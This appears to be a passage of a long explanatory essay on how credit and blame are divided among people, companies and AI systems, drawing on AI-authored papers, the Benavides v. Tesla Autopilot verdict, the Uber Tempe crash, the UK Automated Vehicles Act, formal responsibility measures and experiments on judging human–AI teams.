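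People usually earn credit through skill, effort or a good idea, but they can deserve blame just for failing to check. If a doctor has a chatbot write a patient leaflet and barely looks at it, she deserves little praise if the leaflet is clear and helpful, but having written little of it is no excuse if it gives the wrong dose. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues described this as a credit–blame asymmetry in 2023.

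In the experiment reported in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text. The person had used a standard language model, a model trained on their own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit for a beneficial text produced with the personally trained model than for one produced with the standard model. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than those who had used no AI.

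This fits the asymmetry, because the kind of help affected credit much more than blame. The experiment measures the credit and blame people assign, which may differ from what users deserve. Still, its results suggest that a scientist who relies on AI gets less credit if the paper is good and just as much blame if it is bad. That could encourage careful checking, but it also gives scientists a reason to hide their use of AI.

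Credit for the 3SUM result is harder to divide than the paper's first page suggests. Years earlier, Vassilevska Williams had thought of the approach that Claude later used, and she and her doctoral student Shyan Akmal had tried it with other algebraic identities, without success. Akmal wrote up the attempts in March 2023. After the paper came out, Vassilevska Williams gave those notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models. With two prompts, each model reached the key algorithm in roughly an hour. Without the notes, neither model completed even the first step in three attempts. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that the approach was the hard part and that people had already found it. They do not show that Anthropic's internal model took the approach from the two researchers, since the notes were unpublished.

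*Where I Stand on AI*, an essay by a mathematician, asks what would be wrong with a professor posting a student's proof under his name alone, with a note that it was "student generated, professor verified". One answer is that the student loses credit she needs for her career, whereas an AI needs no such credit. But the professor also adds a discovery he did not make to his list of publications, and he would gain just as much if an AI had made it. Careful readers can learn from the note how he got the proof, but hiring committees may only count the titles.

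### Venues that list AI as an author

A few venues have reversed the journals' rule. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI as its main author and used AI systems as reviewers. People could be co-authors. A checklist recorded how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from people and how much from AI. This is more detail than most journals ask for, but the AI still cannot answer for the paper. A language model does not remember a project unless someone stores the records for it, so a reader who found an invented reference would have to ask a human co-author.

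Anthropic's 3-SAT paper goes further by naming Claude as its only author, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The paper is also on Hexagon, an online archive for mathematics, as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Its entry there lists Anthropic as the contributor, describes the text as primarily AI-generated, and rates human understanding of it as "some parts".

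Listing Claude as author and Anthropic as contributor credits the AI and makes a company answerable for the work. This meets COPE's legal objection, since a company can hold copyright and declare its interests. It would not satisfy the ICMJE, which lets a group be listed as an author only if it identifies the members who can take responsibility, because the archive entry names no people.

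## A fatal Tesla crash and the division of fault

Alman and Vassilevska Williams chose to take responsibility for a proof that an AI had found. Drivers and carmakers rarely volunteer to take responsibility after a crash, so a court may have to divide the fault between the driver and the company whose software was helping to drive. In August 2025 a Miami jury did this in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the first federal verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

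### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), and both sides accepted most of them. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home. He had switched on Autopilot, which combined a cruise control that kept its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. On a road like this, the cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, overriding the limit but leaving other parts of Autopilot running. The two sides disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking was still running.

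Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign, where Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside their parked Chevrolet Tahoe. McGee drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck them both. Benavides Leon died and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee admitted that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about eleven seconds at 62 miles per hour.

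Tesla had not designed Autopilot for this road. The owner's manual warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with "a fully attentive driver", but the software did not stop McGee from using Autopilot here. Autopilot was a Level 2 system in the car industry's classification, which means that the driver must watch the road and be ready to brake and steer, just as if the system were off.

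McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to stop at stop signs. He also believed that the car would stop before it hit a parked vehicle, so although he knew that looking away was dangerous, he thought the car would prevent the worst consequences.

### What each side argued

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee separately. In their case against Tesla, they argued that the car was defective in three ways. It had no geofencing, which would have used the car's location to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. It had no camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and relied on sensing his hands on the wheel. And its automatic brakes responded only to hazards in its own lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

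McGee's record supported the complaint about monitoring. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had data on this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

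In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla added that the plaintiffs' experts had not found any comparable car with all three of the missing features. Requiring all three is a fairly high standard, since General Motors had offered two of them, geofencing and a driver-facing camera, on a Cadillac since 2017.

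Tesla's argument about causation is harder to answer. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. One of them, the robotics professor Mary Cummings, thought he had reached for the phone because he trusted the car to make up for his inattention. But McGee never testified to this, and she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The jury had to use his record and his beliefs about what this car could do to infer how he would have behaved in another one.

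It is easier to show that Tesla knew of the danger. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, federal accident investigators recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. The company had good reason to expect that some drivers would look away on roads like the one where McGee crashed, even though nobody there could have predicted that he would drop his phone that evening. Federal safety regulators later found that Autopilot's controls did not keep drivers attentive enough and that its name was misleading. Those findings came after McGee's crash, so they are better evidence of a defect than of what Tesla knew in 2019.

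### A third of the fault and $243 million

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the fault for a harm into percentages, and in Florida each party generally pays only for its own share. In this case, the jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury valued the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries.

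Tesla's share was $42.57 million and McGee's was $86.43 million. Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share. The verdict did not order McGee to pay it either, because he had settled and was not a defendant, so the plaintiffs receive only the settlement amount from him.

The jury then awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought the total damages against Tesla to $242.57 million, 82% of them punitive.

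Tesla owes so much because its 33% share of the fault reduced only the compensation. Punitive damages depend on the defendant's conduct and ability to pay, and the jurors could not impose them on McGee. According to Hanson Bridgett, the jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and were told to consider what Tesla knew, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. The $200 million they awarded in punitive damages is about 0.02% of Tesla's estimated value of about a trillion dollars.

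Compensation and punitive damages also require different kinds of fault. The plaintiffs won compensation under strict liability, so they did not have to prove that Tesla was careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, warns that juries in such cases may punish a company that was only slightly careless or not at fault. It argues that punitive damages are wrong where a company met industry standards or took steps to reduce the risk, or where someone else was mainly responsible. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers.

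Meeting industry standards is some evidence that a company took safety seriously, though weaker evidence if investigators have told the company that the usual practice is dangerous. The argument that someone else was mainly responsible is less persuasive, because a company can behave outrageously and still contribute less than half of the fault for a particular death.

The jury had no formula for the percentages and had to use its judgement, although researchers have proposed formal measures of responsibility. The percentages also have to add up to 100, whereas moral blame has no fixed total. If a supplier had fitted McGee's car with faulty brakes, the jury might have given the supplier 20% and reduced McGee's share, but McGee would have been just as careless.

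Tesla's liability also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver with two thirds of the fault would collect nothing. If McGee had hit a tree and died, his family might have received nothing from Tesla, even though the car and his mistake would have been the same.

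### Three times which figure

Before the trial, Tesla refused a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). After the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages.

In October 2025, while that request was pending, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Cummings has said this data let the plaintiffs show what the car had detected. Even if McGee deserved most of the blame, the victims were entitled to an explanation of what the car did, and Tesla held the records needed to explain it.

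In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). The CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* reports her reasoning that McGee might have had trouble reading the warnings in the owner's manual, and that they were more like instructions than warnings.

Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They ask the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they ask it to remove the punitive damages or at least reduce them to "three times the net compensatory damages".

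Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed to a three-to-one limit before the trial, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagree about whether they meant net or gross compensatory damages. The net figure is Tesla's share of the compensation, $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and would reduce the jury's punitive award by about $72 million. The gross figure is the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and would leave the award unchanged.

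| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded, within three times the full $129 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

The attorneys general propose the $127.71 million limit as a fallback. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than $42.57 million.

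According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which also supports Tesla, Bloom used the gross figure. The Chamber objects that a company with 1% of the fault for $1 million of harm could then face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times its share of the compensation. It also cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with what the defendant owed after the jury's reduction for fault.

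That case seems to support Tesla's reading of the law. The moral question is more evenly balanced, because a company that recklessly helps to cause a death has helped to cause the whole death. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending.

### The safety driver in Tempe

An earlier crash had a very different outcome. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel as a safety driver, whose job was to take over if something went wrong.

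The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

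The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that her phone had distracted her. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

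Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so it did not escape liability entirely. The contrast with Tesla is therefore partly between criminal and civil law. Prosecutors had to show that a particular party had committed a crime, while the plaintiffs in Florida could win compensation by proving a defect. But nothing in the board's findings suggests that Vasquez's conduct mattered so much more than Uber's that she alone should have a criminal record.

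### When the nearest person takes the blame

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what the system did.

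One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had had little practice flying by hand in those conditions.

Elish's idea combines two claims, that the person had little control and that the person took blame that belonged elsewhere. Either can be true without the other. Vasquez had more control than the pilots in one respect, because she only had to watch the road and brake to stop the car. Tempe police concluded that she could have avoided the crash. So she deserved some blame and was not only a scapegoat.

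The claim about misplaced blame fits her case better. Uber had given her the dull job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, removed the colleague who might have noticed she was distracted, and switched off the automatic braking that might have made up for her inattention. By Thompson's standard for executives whose arrangements make lapses likely, people at Uber shared the blame for Herzberg's death, but none of them faced charges.

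McGee fits the idea less well because he owned the car, chose to use Autopilot on that road, had repeatedly restarted it after strikeouts and was pressing the accelerator himself. Someone with that much control does not become a crumple zone just because a company also did something wrong.

Tesla asked the jury to treat McGee as the sole cause of the crash. In a podcast transcript that Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings described the driver as "the scapegoat" who had let the company dodge responsibility in the past. The jury assigned McGee most of the fault but did not treat his carelessness as an excuse for Tesla's design.

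To separate deserved blame from a moral crumple zone, a court could ask what an attentive person in the same seat could have done in the time available, and then who had made inattention likely. The first answer supports blaming both Vasquez and McGee, and the second also implicates Uber and Tesla. The same questions would suit an office where a person must approve an AI's decisions with only a few seconds for each.

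### Moving responsibility away from the driver's seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would settle much of this in advance. Before anyone can use a car as self-driving, the government must authorise it as able to travel legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without a person monitoring it. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. Services that carry passengers with nobody in charge of the vehicle also need a licensed operator.

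Suppose a woman is reading while an authorised car drives her along the motorway, and the car hits a stationary van. Under the Act, she is the "user-in-charge" and would not be guilty of careless driving, because she was not responsible for how the car drove. The regulator could instead fine the company, require it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer would compensate the van driver and could then try to recover the money from the company.

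The woman would still have to be fit to drive and ready to take over if the car signalled her to. If she ignored the signal, she would lose her immunity once the time allowed for taking over ran out.

A crumple zone could return here. A reader who looks up from her novel needs time to work out where the other cars are. If the car gave her too little, the law would blame her for a situation she had no real chance to control. The risk depends largely on how much warning the government requires a car to give before authorising it.

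The Act also provides for inspectors who would investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. Companies that withheld safety information from the regulator could face criminal charges. The plaintiffs obtained Tesla's crash data only with a researcher's help, which shows why a duty to disclose such information is useful.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its main provisions still depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it aimed to permit small pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no British driver has the new immunity yet.

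Even if fully in force, the Act would not have protected McGee or Vasquez. Autopilot needed an attentive driver, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and McGee would have remained responsible for his driving. Uber's car was an unfinished prototype, and the immunity would not cover a safety driver testing an unauthorised car. The Act could have affected Tesla's advertising, because it makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make drivers think it can drive itself.

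The Act may also give carmakers a reason to stop short of full automation. A company that seeks authorisation accepts responsibility for every mile its software drives, while one that sells a very capable assistance system can still blame the driver, who has less to do and is more likely to look away. Hanson Bridgett similarly points out that when a truck has no driver, there is nobody to take two thirds of the fault. Verdicts like the one in Miami reduce the advantage of keeping a driver to blame, though the size of the reduction depends partly on which figure the Eleventh Circuit decides to multiply by three.

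## Calculating each member's share of responsibility

The Miami jurors divided responsibility by judgement, but computer scientists have proposed several formulas for doing so. Each formula uses a description of who did what to give every member of a team a score. The formulas measure different things, so they can give the same clerk a score of 1/2, 1/3 or 0 for the same mistake.

Suppose the town council that paid the wrong firm now has the clerk and two AI agents check each invoice. The name agent compares the supplier's name with earlier invoices, and the account agent compares account numbers. All three vote without seeing each other's votes, and the council pays if at least two approve. A fraudster sends a $20,000 invoice in the name of a real paving company, and the council pays it.

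### How close each checker came to deciding the outcome

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. A party that caused the outcome scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. Any other party scores 0. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter could reverse the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

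If all three checkers approved the fake invoice, the clerk could not have stopped the payment by rejecting the invoice, because two approvals would have remained. One agent's vote would have to change before hers could decide the outcome, so k is 1, and she and each agent score 1/2. If the account agent rejected the invoice and the other two approved it, the clerk and the name agent each score 1 and the account agent scores 0.

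Now suppose the council drops the account agent and pays only if the clerk and the name agent both approve. If they approve the fake invoice, each again scores 1, since either could have stopped the payment.

The scores add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the others, whereas a jury's percentages must total 100. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, warns that the measure "does not act like probability at all". Totals above 1 make it awkward for dividing costs, but they are reasonable. If two people could each have stopped a payment, neither becomes half as responsible because the other was there. Similarly, under joint and several liability, which Chockler and Halpern discuss, a victim can collect the whole loss from one wrongdoer if the other has no money.

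It is more troubling that a member's score can fall as the team grows. If the clerk and 100 agents all approved an invoice under majority voting, 50 others would have to change their votes before hers decided the outcome. Her score would be only 1/51, even if she never opened the invoice. Engineers would welcome such low scores, because they mean no single failure can bring the system down. But the clerk could use hers to argue that the others would have approved the payment anyway, an excuse that Thompson rejects.

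The scores also depend on how we describe the team. If both of the council's agents run on the same language model and make the same mistakes, it may be more accurate to treat them as one voter with two votes. That voter then scores 1 and the clerk scores 0, because her single vote can never change the result. Halpern makes the same point with two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes. He thinks the definition is useful partly because it makes people argue about which description of the world is right. It would help the council to discuss this before it counts the two agents as separate checks.

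### Shares with a fixed total

When shares must add up to a fixed total, researchers often use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It considers every order in which the three checkers could approve the invoice and counts how often each checker's approval secures the payment. Under majority voting, the second approval always secures it. Each checker comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. If the clerk and the name agent must both approve, each of those two has a share of 1/2.

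*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 because the cars would have had a 12% chance of crashing even if both had braked, and the method assigns that 0.12 to neither car. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

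*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Shapley value to find which step in an AI agent's work caused a failure. Shah's program reruns the agent many times from a chosen step and records how often the agent still fails. If two steps were both necessary for the failure, testing them separately makes each look fully responsible, so their scores add up to about 2. The Shapley value splits the responsibility between them. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about 0.

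This is useful when a system is opaque, because an investigator can measure how much a step mattered without knowing why the agent took it. Having a language model read the log and name the faulty step works badly. On one benchmark, the best such method was right about 14% of the time. But Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools, since rerunning a real payment would send the money again. The council also couldn't test its clerk on the same invoice 300 times, because she would remember it from earlier attempts.

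### What each party believed

A score of 1 seems harsh if the clerk had no reason to suspect the invoice. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. They average a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighting each by how likely the party thought it was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

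Suppose the clerk and the name agent must both approve each payment, and the vendor that built the agent has told the clerk that 1% of the payments they both approve are fraudulent. When she approves one, she sees a 1% chance that she is helping to pay a fraudster, in which case her degree of responsibility for the loss is 1. Otherwise there is no loss. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. The vendor's degree of responsibility for a fraudulent payment is also 1, because the council could not have paid without the agent's approval. But the vendor knew from its own tests that the true figure was 10%, so its degree of blame is 0.10.

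On this measure the vendor is ten times as much to blame as the clerk. Converting the scores into shares of 91% and 9%, as a jury might, would be a mistake, because a rise in one score would not lower the other. If the vendor had known that the figure was 20%, the clerk's score would still be 0.01.

The result also depends on which outcome we ask about. If the clerk approves 300 payments a year, then at the vendor's figure of 1%, the chance that at least one is fraudulent is about 95%. Her degree of blame is 0.01 for one bad payment but about 0.95 for letting some fraud through over the year. Courts applying California's law face a similar choice when they decide what a company had to foresee.

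Calculating blame from people's actual beliefs rewards ignorance. A vendor that never tested its agent and believed it was perfect would score 0. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. His degree of blame is 0 based on what he believed, but high based on what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked her blood pressure. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and a lawyer would have to persuade the court to use one or the other.

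The measure leaves out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. A score of 0.01 may be acceptable if the only way to avoid the risk was to stop paying suppliers, but it is harder to excuse if the clerk could have phoned the paving company in two minutes.

### Who could have stopped the payment alone

Other researchers start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its standard wording in a 1969 paper arguing against it. Jiang and Naumov (2025) turn the principle into a strict test in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. A member is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if that member alone could have prevented it, whatever the others did.

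If all three checkers approve the fake invoice under majority voting, none of them is responsible by this test, because the other two could have outvoted any one who refused. If the clerk and the name agent must both approve the invoice, and both do, then both are responsible, because either could have stopped the payment.

| How the council came to pay | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Counterfactually responsible |
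|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all three approve | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | Nobody |
| Majority vote, two approve | 1 for each approver | 1/2 for each approver | Nobody |
| Clerk and name agent must both approve | 1 each | 1/2 each | Both |

The measures differ most on the 2–1 vote. Given how the others voted, the clerk would have saved the money by rejecting the invoice, so her degree of responsibility is 1. But the votes were secret, and she could not have guaranteed that result when she cast hers.

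Computer scientists call a case a responsibility gap when the last column lists nobody. The same gaps would arise with three human clerks, so they do not depend on whether an AI can be a moral agent.

Counterfactual responsibility is also a poor guide to blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. By their definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have avoided it by driving on, while the lorry driver is not because he could no longer stop. Most people would ask why the lorry was so close, since the driver may have been unable to stop only because of how he had been driving earlier.

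### Procedures without gaps

Requiring two approvals closes the gap for payments the council should not have made, but not for payments it wrongly withholds. If the name agent wrongly rejects the roofer's next invoice, the clerk cannot overrule it. The agent could not have guaranteed payment either, since the clerk might have refused. So nobody is counterfactually responsible for leaving the roofer unpaid. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, find the same pattern in the rule that two officers must turn their keys together to launch an American nuclear missile. Each officer is responsible if the missile is launched, but neither is responsible if they fail to launch it when they should have.

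They prove that, if everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps only if it is what they call an elected dictatorship. In such a procedure, however events unfold, at some point one member could have secured either result alone. The council would meet this condition if the agents only gave advice and the clerk decided, or if the finance manager could either decide herself or pass the invoice to the three checkers. In the second case, she would be responsible even for decisions on invoices she passed to the checkers, like a dean in one of their examples who can hand an unpopular decision to a committee.

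Having several people responsible can be a problem too, because each may blame the others or wait for them to act. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when two members act in turn, the only way to rule this out is to let one of them decide alone. The council would lose a lot by doing that, because a second approval catches some frauds that the first one misses, and making losses rarer matters more than having only one party to question about each loss.

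The clerk's power to decide may mean little if she cannot tell a real invoice from a fake one. In the first of these papers, Naumov and Tao discuss a man who draws a straw without knowing which is the short one. It seems wrong to blame him for not picking the other straw, though he could have. They therefore consider a stricter definition of responsibility, under which a member must also have known how to prevent the outcome. The clerk can always prevent fraud by refusing every invoice, but if the agents are opaque and she has no other information, she may have no way to pay the honest suppliers and refuse the rest. In such cases, giving one member the final say no longer guarantees that somebody is responsible.

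Checking a large procedure for gaps can be very hard, even if each member acts only once and in a fixed order. A procedure has no gaps if, in every course of events that ends badly, some member could have prevented the harm whatever later members did. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this is Π₃-complete, which puts it on the third level of a hierarchy of hard problems that starts with those in the P versus NP question. Checking that no two members are ever responsible at once is Π₂-complete, one level down. Unexpectedly, checking for both faults together is also Π₂-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast general method exists for any of the three checks.

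These results concern the worst case. The council's three checkers can vote in eight different ways, which the council can list in under a minute. With 40 members there are about a trillion ways, so an organisation that uses many agents has good reason to keep its approval rules simple.

### Responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible

When nobody could have prevented a loss alone, somebody may still have been able to ensure that someone would be responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility. For example, a reviewer who fails to review an assigned conference paper is responsible for the missing review. If the conference chair never assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that gap in responsibility.

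Suppose the council's three checkers go back to majority voting, but now vote in turn and can see the earlier votes. The name agent and then the account agent approve the fake invoice, which settles the matter before the clerk votes. None of the three could have guaranteed that the council kept its money. But if either agent had rejected the invoice, the payment could have gone through only if a later voter who could have stopped it approved it instead. Both agents therefore have second-order responsibility, and the clerk has none. Under majority voting, putting a person last is no safeguard once two agents have approved, because her vote can't change the result. If the clerk had voted first, she would have had second-order responsibility too.

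Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of n members acts once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, someone is always responsible at some level up to the nth. With three checkers, at least one is responsible at the third level or lower. Deciding whether the first d levels are enough to ensure that someone is always responsible is Π_{2d+1}-complete, so each extra level moves the problem two steps up the polynomial hierarchy.

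The guarantee that somebody is responsible is limited, because that somebody may be an AI agent. In the council's case, the two members with second-order responsibility are both AI agents. If AI agents cannot deserve blame, finding them responsible in this sense does little to help anyone who wants to hold a person accountable. The analysis becomes more useful if it includes the finance manager who chose majority voting. If she had given the clerk the final say instead, the clerk would have been responsible for any fraud that got through. So the manager also has second-order responsibility, and people can ask her why she chose that rule.

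### How people judge a driver and an AI

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg built a formula mainly to predict how people judge responsibility, which was not the main purpose of the formulas above. They tested it on 50 people, who watched 16 simulated drives in which a woman called Jane and an AI shared a car and failed to reach her workplace on time. Jane knew which roads were closed, the AI knew where traffic was heavy, and neither knew about accidents. At some point the AI asked Jane which of them should drive the rest of the way.

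Participants rated Jane's responsibility and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could rate both highly. The lending experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) instead used a single scale with the person at one end and the AI at the other.

The model calculated Jane's responsibility from how likely she was to have made the other choice, given what she knew, and whether that choice would have got them there on time. Its results had a correlation of 0.83 with her average ratings across the drives, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model based on how long she drove. For the AI, the simpler model did better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64, although the AI's ratings varied little from drive to drive.

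One explanation is that people judge a human by whether they chose well, but judge an AI only by how much it did. The evidence is modest. In pairs of otherwise identical drives, Jane's rating was about 6.5 points higher when the other choice would have succeeded, but the margin of error included zero. Participants also differed a great deal. The time Jane spent driving best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model best predicted those of only three.

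*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants saw a human as more of a cause than an AI even when both did the same thing. They also saw the developer as an important cause, which reduced how much of a cause they considered the user, but not the AI. A court could take such findings as a warning that jurors may judge the person using the AI too harshly, but the findings cannot show how much responsibility that person has.

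### What the formulas cannot settle

The degree of responsibility applies to anything that can be a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, a forest fire needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match, and the lightning and the arsonist each score 1. A score of 1 for the name agent is therefore not evidence that it is a moral agent. The degree of responsibility is a graded form of causal responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it.

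The degree of blame comes closer to blameworthiness, but calculating it requires beliefs. The name agent's log might show that it gave the fake invoice a 3% chance of being fraudulent. Putting that figure into the formula would give a degree of blame of 0.03. List and his critics disagree about whether such a figure is a belief and whether the agent understood why paying a fraudster would be wrong. The calculation assumes an answer to both questions.

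A formula also can't determine what people should have known. If the clerk had no reason to doubt the vendor's figure of 1%, her degree of blame is 0.01. If her job included asking for the test results, and the vendor would have shown them to her, it is 0.10. To choose between these figures, the council would have to look at her duties, training and how much time she had for each invoice.

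## A lending team and the requirement that a human decides

People may judge a case like the council clerk's differently because she was working with a machine. Greg Nyilasy and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested this in four lending experiments with 1,801 participants, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*.

### One mistake and two possible partners

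Participants read about a two-member team that assesses loan applications at a bank. An audit later finds that the team made a harmful mistake, but nothing in the story indicates which member caused it. Both members are human in one version, while in the other, one of them is an AI system with the same job.

Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score put more of it on the human they were judging. Some imagined being that person, and others judged an employee as outside observers. The first experiment used a single slider. The others averaged three sliders: whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment.

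| Experiment | Mistake | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner | Gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagining oneself (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 | 0.24 |
| 2: observing (602 people) | Falsified client information | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 | 0.71 |
| 2: observing | Wrong file numbers | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 | 0.60 |
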